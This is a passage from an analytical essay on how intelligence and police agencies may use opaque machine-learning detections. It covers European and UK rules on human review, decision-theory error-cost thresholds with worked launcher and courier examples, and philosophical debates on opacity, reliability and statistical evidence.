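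That is the lowest tier in the courier case. The French services could use an automated result to cue a human reviewer, but not to cue another sensor directly. However, this EU rule generally doesn't apply if an agency intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on a company. The phone's user then has to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

### What counts as human review

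National rules vary widely in what they require of a human reviewer. The useful test of each rule is whether a reviewer who sees only the courier score and cannot check it would satisfy the rule.

| Rule | What has to happen | Is a reviewer who sees only the score enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive, as read in 2022 | Someone reviews the match and finds grounds for reasonable suspicion before passing it on | No |
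| Dutch intelligence act, Article 60 | The service has something besides the automated result before taking or promoting measures | Probably not, but the other material could be thin |
| UK police | A person is meaningfully involved in the decision | Doubtful |
| UK intelligence services | A person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Probably yes |

The Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 allows the country's two services to compare data automatically, search it with profiles and look for patterns in it. Article 60 bars them from taking or promoting measures against a person solely on the results. "Promoting" matters because the services have no power to arrest anyone and have to pass information to authorities that do. The rule therefore partly overlaps with *SCHUFA*, but it includes no test of how much weight the result carried. The address shared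 with a suspect's cousin might again be enough to avoid the rule.

In Britain, section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* bars intelligence services from making a decision based on "entirely" automated processing if it significantly affects someone. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 replaced "solely" with "entirely" and added a definition. A decision is now entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The human doesn't have to use that opportunity, so the ban doesn't apply even when an analyst has ten minutes to approve 200 scores and approves every one. It also doesn't apply to a decision that the law requires or authorises.

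Parliament set a higher standard for the police in the same reform, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Part 5, a police decision is solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If an officer saw only the score and approved it, profiling produced more or less the whole decision, so the involvement would be hard to call meaningful. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The police may also skip the usual safeguards for national security reasons, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A person could therefore be arrested before that review takes place.

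Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusually specific about high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The two-person rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

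It makes sense to have two people review a face match, because each can compare the photographs and one may notice what the other missed. Many police policies on facial recognition also treat a match only as a lead. A second reviewer of the courier score, however, would see the same 0.87 as the first and could sign off on it but not check it.

Human review can still be useful when a detection can't be checked, if the reviewer has additional knowledge. They might know that two brothers share the phone, or that the model did badly in that city last month. A rule that requires review but not such knowledge can leave the reviewer with nothing to do except agree.

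### Challenging a secret score

A person can contest a detection only if he knows that it exists. Section 97 of the British Act, in Part 4 on intelligence services processing, gives people a right to intervene in certain automated decisions that the law requires or authorises. The service has to notify them, and they can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with human involvement. But the Act also lets a service set these rights aside where national security requires it. A service is unlikely to notify a suspected courier while it is still following him, and it may not want to afterwards either.

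In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice tried to accommodate secrecy. Authorities don't have to show a passenger the criteria or the program during the administrative stage, but they must enable him to understand how these work so that he can decide whether to go to court. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. The European Data Protection Board wants clear rules and procedural safeguards for when authorities withhold information.

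A closed hearing works if the state has reasons it wants to keep secret. A judge can read an informant's statement and ask how the informant knew. If the state's only ground is an unexplained score, the judge gets the score, the model's test results and thousands of phone records, but no explanation of why the model flagged this man. She could decide that the test results were good enough, or refuse to accept the score without other evidence. But she couldn't examine the reasons on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see them, as she normally does with secret evidence. A separate post on Verfassungsblog adds that apparently neutral criteria can produce discriminatory results, which are especially hard to prove when neither the judge nor the person affected knows how the criteria interact.

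### The case for more latitude at the start

Intelligence services have a good reason for wanting looser rules at the screening stage. According to Verfassungsblog, the European Commission says PNR criteria are meant to find people whom law enforcement doesn't yet know about. A search for unknown people can't start from reasonable suspicion of a particular person, so strictly requiring it would end this kind of screening. Most people flagged by mistake also lose much less than someone arrested by mistake. Oerlemans (2020), writing about metadata analysis by the Dutch services, warned that they may do their job less well if they can barely use this power in practice. He wanted rules that were workable for the services and still protected the people in the data.

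Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in its April 2022 ruling on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service. The service may watch people at an earlier stage than the police because it can't arrest or search anyone itself. In return, it must meet strict conditions before it passes what it learns to an authority that can. This is probably the best legal defence of the tiers. But the freedom to watch people early depends on the barrier between watching and acting, and a police force that acts on nearly every score it receives has removed that barrier.

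The same court was stricter on automated analysis in February 2023, when it ruled on police powers in Hesse and Hamburg. Both states had allowed their police to link and analyse data they already held. The judges treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection, because it can reveal things about people that no single record shows. Its seriousness depends on the data and the method. A serious intrusion requires at least signs of a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. Neither law met that standard. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

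The judges said that using self-learning systems could be particularly intrusive, but didn't ban them. Citing the EU court's remarks on opacity in *Ligue des droits humains*, they warned that the results could become increasingly hard to trace and that the state might lose control of the system. Their approach gives the police much more freedom to run simple searches than to use software that rates how dangerous people are. A search for every record containing a suspect's phone number would usually face fairly lenient limits. The courier score would face fairly strict ones as soon as the model produced it, even if nobody ever acted on it.

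## How the cost of error sets the threshold for use

The rules on reports and on action against people generally get stricter as the possible harm grows, but none sets a minimum probability that a detection is correct. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate that minimum, but someone must first estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be.

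### The formula

Suppose an official must decide whether to use a detection that has a probability *p* of being correct. If she uses it and it is wrong, the false alarm costs *F*. If she ignores it and it was right, the miss costs *M*. On average, using the detection costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and ignoring it costs *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

so she should use the detection if *p* is higher than this and ignore it if *p* is lower.

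*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of this idea to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether a patient is likely enough to be ill to justify treatment. It also applies to machine-learning models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model's scores are accurate probabilities, the best score at which to start acting depends only on the relative cost of false alarms and misses.

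With some invented costs, the formula gives very different thresholds for different uses of a launcher detection.

| Use | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a miss (*M*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second look | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Publish a judgment | 20 | 10 | about 67% |
| Strike | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Each row has its own scale, because only the ratio of *F* to *M* affects the threshold. In the last row, *M* is 1 because the example treats a wrong strike as 99 times worse than a missed chance to strike. Multiplying both *F* and *M* by a thousand would not change the threshold.

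The formula supports tiered thresholds, since uses in which errors do more harm require a higher probability. But it doesn't consider whether a detection is explained, so an unexplained detection with a 70 percent chance of being correct passes the test for a published judgment, while a fully explained one with a 50 percent chance fails. Setting a separate threshold for unexplained detections therefore requires another argument, such as that nobody can estimate *p* well without an explanation.

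The cost of an error also depends on the target. If intruding on an innocent phone user raises *F* from 1 to 10, the threshold for a second look rises from 1 percent to 9 percent.

### Ten launchers among 10,000 sites

The numbers in this example are invented too. A model searches 10,000 sites, 10 of which have launchers. Its detection rate is 90 percent and its false alarm rate is 1 percent, so it flags 9 of the launchers and about 100 of the other 9,990 sites. Only about 8 percent of its flags are right, even though it classifies 99 percent of the sites correctly.

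*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) shows the same effect with a company drug test. The test catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-users, but if only 2 percent of employees use drugs, 28 percent of those who test positive are users. McClelland suggests that agencies use such examples to explain to policy-makers why a search for rare events always produces many false alarms.

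At ten minutes a site, an analyst can check all the flagged sites in about 18 hours, while checking every site would take 1,667 hours. A flag has an 8 percent chance of being right, which is well above the 1 percent needed to justify a second look but far below the 67 percent needed for a published judgment. This leads to the usual compromise of using flags as cues but not publishing them as judgments. The compromise is necessary here because launchers are rare, not because the model is opaque. If half the sites had launchers, about 99 percent of the same model's flags would be right, and an agency could publish them without anyone knowing why the model had raised them.

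Rarity also affects how to interpret scores that look like probabilities. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers trained the courier model on equal numbers of couriers and other people, and 87 percent of the phones in that mix that scored 0.87 belonged to couriers. If only one phone in 1,000 in the city belongs to a courier, the same score means a probability of about 0.7 percent. That is too low to justify another look at a shed, let alone at a person. The correction also assumes that the city's couriers and delivery drivers behave like those in the training data.

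The formula also holds only if the analyst has time to check every flag that passes. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from decisions with a fixed quota. An analyst who can check only 50 sites before her deadline should start with the most likely ones, and some flags that pass the 1 percent threshold will have to wait.

### What a second look is worth

Information is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this idea to derive two thresholds for the probability that a patient is ill. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because a test isn't worth its cost and risk. She should treat without testing if it is above the upper threshold, and test only if it is between the two. An intelligence agency faces a choice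 with the same structure when it decides whether to ignore a detection, treat it as a cue or act on it.

For the launcher, suppose that an analyst working independently of the model recognises 90 percent of real launchers and mistakes 2 percent of other objects for launchers. Suppose also that a false report is 200 times as bad as the effort of one look. If the only aim is to decide whether to publish, Böttcher and Felder's version of the formulas makes a look worthwhile when the probability is between about 5 and 95 percent. The lower limit is above the 1 percent in the table because it counts only the benefit of one published judgment, but a look might also help to warn nearby troops or plan the next satellite pass.

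The 8 percent flags fall inside this range. After the analyst has looked at all of them, the results are as follows.

| Stage | Real launchers | Other sites | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the model | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Confirmed by an independent analyst | about 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Confirmed by an anchored analyst | about 8 | 10 | 45% |

An independent second look raises the probability to about 80 percent, which is enough to publish. A further check by an equally good and independent analyst would raise it to about 99.5 percent, which is enough even for a strike. But that figure depends heavily on the checks being independent. Böttcher and Felder also assume independent tests, and acknowledge that real results may be correlated. Two analysts who study the same image of an inflatable decoy will probably make the same mistake. If just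 one of the 10,000 sites held a decoy that fooled the model and both analysts, the probability would fall from 99.5 percent to about 88 percent. An agency planning a strike would do better to use a different kind of sensor than to ask a third analyst to look at the same image.

Anchoring is another way to lose independence. The analyst usually sees the box and its label, "possible missile launcher", before she has formed a view. If the label raises her false alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent, she confirms 10 false flags along with the 8 real launchers. The probability then reaches only 45 percent, too low to publish. It wouldn't help much if the label also made her better at spotting real launchers, since the figure would be only 47 percent even if she recognised all nine. Yet on paper the finding looks the same as before, because a model flagged the site and a human confirmed it. Her manager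 might notice only that she now confirms 17 percent of flags instead of 9 percent. (How strongly labels influence real reviewers is a question for experiments.)

An agency should therefore consider the person who reviews the model's output before adjusting the model. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated alarms in settings such as cockpits and power plants, where an operator checks each alarm. They found that the setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together, and that designers should take the operator's workload into account. Suppose a looser setting raised the launcher model's detection rate to 97 percent and its false alarm rate to 1.5 percent. On average it would find another 0.7 launchers and produce 50 more false flags. About 1.4 percent of the extra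 flags would be right, which is barely enough to justify eight more hours of checking, and only if the extra work doesn't make the analyst careless with the other flags.

These calculations treat the model as a yes-or-no test with fixed error rates, but it produces a graded score. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the same simplification leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An agency could likewise accept lower scores along a stretch of border where it has other reasons to expect launchers.

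For the phone analyst, a second test has to come from another source, and its value depends on how much more often it points to couriers than to other people. Suppose a flagged phone also has an 8 percent chance of belonging to a courier. If a week's search would find a link like the address shared with a suspect's cousin for 60 percent of couriers and 30 percent of everyone else, finding one raises the probability only to about 15 percent. That may be enough to satisfy a sole-basis rule, but it is far below 67 percent. If a surveillance team instead sees a handover of a kind it would see from 70 percent of couriers and 0.5 percent of other people, the probability rises to about 92 percent.

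### When urgency justifies a lower threshold

Suppose that war seems close, and officials raise their estimate of the cost of failing to report a launcher from 10 to 60. The threshold for a published judgment falls from 67 to 25 percent, so the anchored finding, with its 45 percent chance of being right, now passes even though the evidence for it has not improved.

This may be rational. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that doctors should treat a severely ill patient at a lower probability of disease, because withholding treatment would do more harm. Similarly, *M* has risen if the launcher may fire within the hour and a report would get troops into shelter. But *M* should include only the harm that using the detection could prevent. If the troops are already in shelter and the minister can do nothing before the next satellite pass, *M* has hardly changed,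 however terrible a launch would be. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines in the same calculation. An analyst would make this mistake by counting all the damage from a missile as the cost of not reporting it, but only the embarrassment of a correction as the cost of a false report.

False reports may also do more harm in a crisis. A minister might take no action on a mistaken report of a launcher in peacetime, but order an attack because of it on the edge of war. If *F* rises sixfold, from 20 to 120, and *M* also rises sixfold, the threshold stays at 67 percent. An official who thinks only about the danger of missing something would lower the threshold for no good reason.

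Even when a detection passes the lower threshold, it may be better to check it before publishing. With *F* at 20 and *M* at 60, asking a fresh, unanchored analyst to check the 45 percent finding is worth about 8 units, or two-fifths of the harm from a false report. If the launcher is equally likely to fire at any moment in the next hour, a ten-minute delay loses about 4.5 units, so the agency should wait for the check. If the launcher will fire within twenty minutes, the same delay loses about 13 units, so the agency should publish immediately.

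Agencies may often overestimate *M* after a public failure. McClelland describes how the USS *Stark* failed to treat an Iraqi jet as hostile in May 1987, and two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. He thinks commanders in the Persian Gulf probably became more willing to accept false alarms after that. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. He sees the same pattern in the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false claims about Iraqi weapons that followed. These are only two pairs of events, and each error had other causes, but McClelland also cites experiments in which people changed their thresholds when the costs of errors changed.

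Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it issues warnings more readily until they attack it for false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this cycle "accountability ping-pong". The agency exchanges one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. An analyst may be setting *M* according to the blame he would face, which can differ greatly from the harm to the public. An agency can limit this by deciding before a crisis which facts would raise *M* and by how much. For example, evidence that crews are fuelling missiles might count, but critical press coverage wouldn't.

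Automated systems can also give urgency too much weight. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) describes a system that predicts where ships should be from their position broadcasts and looks for ships that stray. It gives each alert a score between 0 and 1, estimates how the value of a satellite image will change over time, and schedules the satellites to collect as much total value as possible. The score adds urgency to the size of the deviation, so if the two have equal weight, a ship that has barely strayed can score close to 0.5 on urgency alone. The threshold formula instead multiplies the cost of a miss by the probability that there is something to miss, so urgency alone can't justify acting on an alert. The flaw in the system's scoring matters little if the result is a wasted image, but an agency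 shouldn't extend the method to judgments or strikes.

The analyst's estimate of the probability may also be too high. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. An analyst under pressure may therefore overestimate both *M* and *p*, and each mistake makes them more willing to use the detection.

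### What understanding adds

Suppose the agency uses the launcher model on unfamiliar terrain, where its false alarm rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The model still flags 9 launchers, but it also flags 999 other sites. Under 1 percent of the flags are correct, which is just below the threshold for a second look. Checking them all takes the analyst 168 hours, 16 more than finding the 9 launchers is worth.

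It is worse if she doesn't know that the terrain causes problems. In these conditions, an independent look confirms about 8 real launchers and mistakes about 20 other objects for launchers, so only 29 percent of her confirmed findings are right. She publishes them because she believes the figure is 80 percent. With *F* at 20 and *M* at 10, publishing them rather than holding them back does as much net harm as about 16 false reports. Knowing about this one failure condition would be worth that much in a single search, and the agency can compare that value with the cost of testing the model on similar terrain beforehand.

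An explanation for each flag is harder to value this way. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations by how much they improve decisions. They prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who has those inputs and knows how they relate to the truth, because it only repackages information she already has.

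Guo and colleagues emphasise that real people aren't ideal reasoners. This matters most in the courier case, where nobody can absorb all the phone records. If an explanation shows that the score is high because the phone comes on only near border crossings, an analyst who knows from another source that its owner is a customs officer can reduce *p* sharply.

### The launcher nobody looks at

The model in the original example missed one of the 10 launchers, and no later safeguard will find it. When analysts check only what a model has flagged, the overall detection rate is the model's rate multiplied by the analysts' rate, as Böttcher and Felder show for medical tests given in sequence. Here both rates are 90 percent, so the overall rate is 81 percent and the agency finds about 8 of the 10 launchers. Stricter review or a ban on citing the model could reduce false alarms, but neither would lead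 anyone to the unflagged site.

The agency may never learn of the mistake. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor who decides against a biopsy and so cannot observe whether the disease was present. Similarly, an analyst who never opens an image gets no sign that she should have.

It would be hard to justify examining any one unflagged site, because the chance that it has a launcher is about 1 in 10,000, far below the threshold for a second look. But an assessment that there are no other launchers on the border covers all the unflagged sites together. If the model has a 90 percent chance of flagging each of ten launchers, independently of the others, the chance that it flagged all ten is only 35 percent. The real chance may be lower, because the launchers it misses are likely to be the most carefully hidden.

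An analyst could spend 83 hours checking 500 random unflagged sites and have only a 5 percent chance of including the missing launcher. The agency would learn more by testing how often the model finds launchers whose positions the agency already knows, including some that are camouflaged. It could then state that detection rate whenever it reports having found every launcher.

### Can anyone compare these costs?

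Readers could object that these numbers are arbitrary, because no common unit covers a wasted satellite pass, a false report to a minister and a dead civilian. Even in medicine, where researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how best to set a treatment threshold.

But an agency needs only the ratio between the costs of the two errors for each use, not a common unit, and Elkan notes that the costs need not be monetary. An agency that won't publish anything below 95 percent is treating a false report as 19 times worse than a missed one, whether or not anyone has considered that ratio. Scurich (2022) makes this point about aviation security, where officials' current decisions assume a trade-off that may neither optimise safety nor be acceptable to everyone concerned. A ban at every value of *p*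 would treat false reports as infinitely worse than missed ones.

Officials don't have to agree on an exact ratio either. Flores and colleagues recommend evaluating a model over the range of ratios that people find plausible. If everyone accepts that a false report is between one and three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is somewhere between 50 and 75 percent. Anywhere in that range, the independently confirmed launcher passes at 80 percent and the anchored one fails at 45 percent. Officials would have to settle the ratio only for a finding within the range, such as one at 60 percent.

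Weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm works less well when a miss could be catastrophic. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) contrast their own research on forecasting, which aims for many correct warnings with few false ones, with the approach of Taleb and his co-authors, who give priority to warnings of systemic risk even if many prove false. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of about one in a million, and almost any flag will pass. That is tolerable when a flag only prompts a second look. But the same reasoning would permit a strike on almost no evidence if somebody claimed that a miss would be harmful enough, and the person making the claim might be the one who wants to strike. This is probably the best argument within decision theory for a fixed bar on the most serious uses. A fixed bar will sometimes be too high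 or too low, but nobody can lower it in an emergency by exaggerating the harm of a miss.

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to separate judgments of probability from judgments of value, so that analysts can defend their estimates without defending a policy. Analysts would then estimate *p*, and the officials who answer to the public would set the error costs, *F* and *M*. Letting whoever is on shift set the threshold probably won't work well, because *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often can't identify the best settings for an alarm system.

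These replies are more convincing when the detection concerns a shed than when it concerns a person. Some critics hold that detaining the phone's user on statistics alone would be wrong at any ratio of *F* to *M*, so better estimates of *F* or *M* would not resolve their objection.

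## Whether high stakes demand understanding or only reliability

In decision theory, an explanation has value only if it improves somebody's decision. On that view, a well-tested model is good enough for any use whose threshold it meets, including detention. Some critics say nobody can responsibly rely on a model they don't understand when a mistake would be serious. Others think reliability is irrelevant, because even a very probable accusation can rest on the wrong kind of evidence.

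### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

The best argument for the usual compromise comes from the philosophy of science. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, starts from an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which she shows that it is true. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and its origin doesn't matter if experiments support it. Duede argues that a neural network's opacity matters just as little if scientists use its output only to choose what to investigate and then justify their findings by other means.

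In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that summarises part of its structure. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent for chance. Three of the measurements accounted for most of this success. The mathematicians used these three to guess a formula, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and then proved the corrected version. A reader can check the proof without knowing about the network.

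Duede's other example, about predicting where aftershocks occur, does not end in a proof. The existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, previously thought irrelevant, that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. The support for the improved theory comes from the physics and from the theory's own predictions.

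The launcher fits this pattern well because the image serves as the proof. The courier fits it only if something else can serve as the proof, such as a surveillance team seeing a handover. If the team is busy or the man has thrown the phone away, there is no later justification. Anyone who then reports that he is a courier is using the score as the justification, even if the score is labelled a lead.

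A later check must also be able to fail. The mathematicians' first formula failed on knots they had built to break it. An analyst who searches a man's records until some link to a suspect turns up has not run such a test.

Duede accepts that when a decision such as a medical diagnosis rests on an opaque output, being unable to explain the output can raise reasonable doubt about the decision. His argument supports using the courier score to choose whom to study, but not publishing it as a finding.

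### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can read directly when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements.

Rudin particularly objects to adding a second model to explain the first. If the explanation matches the original in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network, don't show how the network used those parts. In her example, the heat map for why a picture might show a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

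She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences. This evidence comes from structured data, where every column has a meaning, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images. Readable models may therefore be easiest to build where analysts most need them. Engineers could turn phone records into features such as the number of trips to the border. They would struggle to do the same with the pixels of a launcher, but an analyst can check that image anyway. It is uncertain whether a few rules could find couriers as well as a neural network can, since the pattern may be spread over thousands of calls.

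Her most useful point for intelligence agencies is that an opaque score is hard to combine with other evidence. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know that. The phone analyst could make the opposite mistake and count much the same fact twice. He might treat the address the man shares with a suspect's cousin as corroboration when the model has already counted the man's calls to the cousin's family. A sole-basis rule works only if someone can tell which evidence is additional, and with an opaque model that may be impossible.

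Rudin considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Agencies could adopt this weaker proposal with little effort.

They might reply that couriers would learn to evade a readable model, but that is a reason to classify the model, which analysts could still read. Rudin doubts such arguments about evasion, because people can improve a well-designed credit score only by becoming better borrowers. However, a courier who knows that the model looks for phones switched on near the border can leave his off and carry on working.

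### Models that people have tested

The case for relying on tested accuracy draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials discredited it. Some medical ethicists conclude that test results can justify relying on an opaque model, as long as doctors use it only for the task it was tested on. Insisting on a model that is easier to understand but less accurate would harm the patients it misdiagnosed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

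The comparison with medicine makes the courier model look better than it is. Doctors often learn whether a patient had the disease, while an agency may never learn whether a man it followed for a month was a courier. Patients who take lithium also benefit from the drug themselves, whereas a false alarm harms the phone's user and other people get the security. Test results provide much better support for the imagery model, because analysts can confirm or reject its flags every day.

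Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the argument from reliability a philosophical basis, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results. But the person also needs reasons to think the process reliable:

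- checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a record of past successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms generally.

The courier model could do well on some of these and still be wrong. If engineers train five networks on the same list of past suspects and all five flag the man, their agreement may only reflect a bias in the list.

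The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a single serious error can discredit an algorithm even though it hardly changes the success rate, such as when a face-matching program that is nearly always right places an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for trusting the algorithm was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He sets out conditions under which users should suspend or revise their trust. He recognises that the problem is more pressing when there is no DNA evidence and people treat the program as an independent source of knowledge. An analyst who has only the courier score is in that position from the start.

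In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that reliability is a property of the machine and its user together. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. They also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should depend on the moral stakes, and they doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

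### Evidence that links the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that opacity rarely prevents people from learning from a model. She compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles with an equally opaque one that guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and scored 91 percent for men when it had five pictures of each. Doctors can learn from the first because much independent research connects a mole's appearance with cancer. The researchers who built the second thought it supported a theory about hormones before birth, but its guesses depended partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject *link uncertainty*.

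The launcher case resembles the mole case, since people know what launchers look like. The courier case would need independent evidence that couriers use their phones differently from delivery drivers. Sullivan also describes a network trained on hospital records that predicted many diseases well but seems to have relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. A courier model might likewise learn which people the police tend to investigate.

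Sullivan is writing about scientific understanding, so a strong link may not be enough to justify action against anyone, and it may be more than a cue requires. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, discusses machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without representing their causes. A regularity is enough to justify a cue that only leads to another satellite image.

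None of these writers discusses the five uses of a detection. Applied to the courier score, their positions have roughly these consequences.

| Use | Justify it later by other means | Use readable models | Rely on tested accuracy | Require evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Redirect a sensor | Allowed | Allowed as exploration | Allowed after basic tests | Allowed as a possibility to investigate |
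| 2. Direct an analyst | Allowed | Allowed as exploration | Allowed after basic tests | Allowed as a possibility to investigate |
| 3. Circulate a labelled machine report | Allowed if readers treat it as a lead | Compare with a readable model first | Allowed with the test results attached | Allowed if the report describes the link |
| 4. Support a finished judgment | Only other evidence counts | Use a readable model if possible | Allowed if tests match the conditions | Allowed if the link is strong |
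| 5. Act against a person | Only other evidence counts | Use a readable model if possible | Allowed in principle, at a very high standard | A strong link is necessary but may not be enough |

They mostly agree about the first two uses, although someone still has to justify intruding on the phone's user. They mainly disagree about whether the score itself can ever count as evidence for a judgment.

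### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Philosophers discuss the connection between stakes and evidence under the name *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

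Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. This is close to the division of labour that Tetlock and Mellers recommend for intelligence agencies, and it suits finished assessments because one report has many readers. A reader planning a satellite pass needs much less certainty than one approving a raid, so no single threshold would suit both.

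But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that value judgments enter even earlier. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue, and their choices could make the chemical look safer or more dangerous. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide whether a man who once carried a parcel for his cousin counts as a courier in the training data. Sullivan (2022) argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that values of this kind also shape the problem of opacity.

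Decision-makers should therefore decide how serious an error would be, but they also need to know which choices other people have already built into the score. The engineers can tell them if they have kept a record of how they labelled the data and what they counted as success, but an analyst who receives only a score of 0.87 can't. That record would help even if nobody could explain any single output.

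### The gatecrasher

All these positions treat the problem as one of getting the facts right, but a case the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described in 1977 suggests that something else is involved. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator with no evidence except that he was there. He probably didn't pay, and a civil court needs only a probability above one half, yet most people think he should win. They tend to think so even if only 10 people paid, which makes it 99 percent likely that he didn't. But they would let the court rule against him if a witness testified that he climbed the fence, although witnesses are often less than 99 percent reliable.

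Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in 1986 that evidence against a person needs an appropriate causal connection to what he did. If a man climbed the fence to get in without paying, his climbing explains why a witness saw him do it. But his failure to pay doesn't explain why hundreds of other people got in free, so the fact that they did lacks the connection needed to be evidence against him.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing evidence for *sensitivity*, meaning whether it would have been different if the accusation were false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have seen him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They also argued that sensitivity matters in practice, because people would have little incentive to obey the law if courts punished them on figures like these. Their own conduct would hardly affect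 their chance of punishment.

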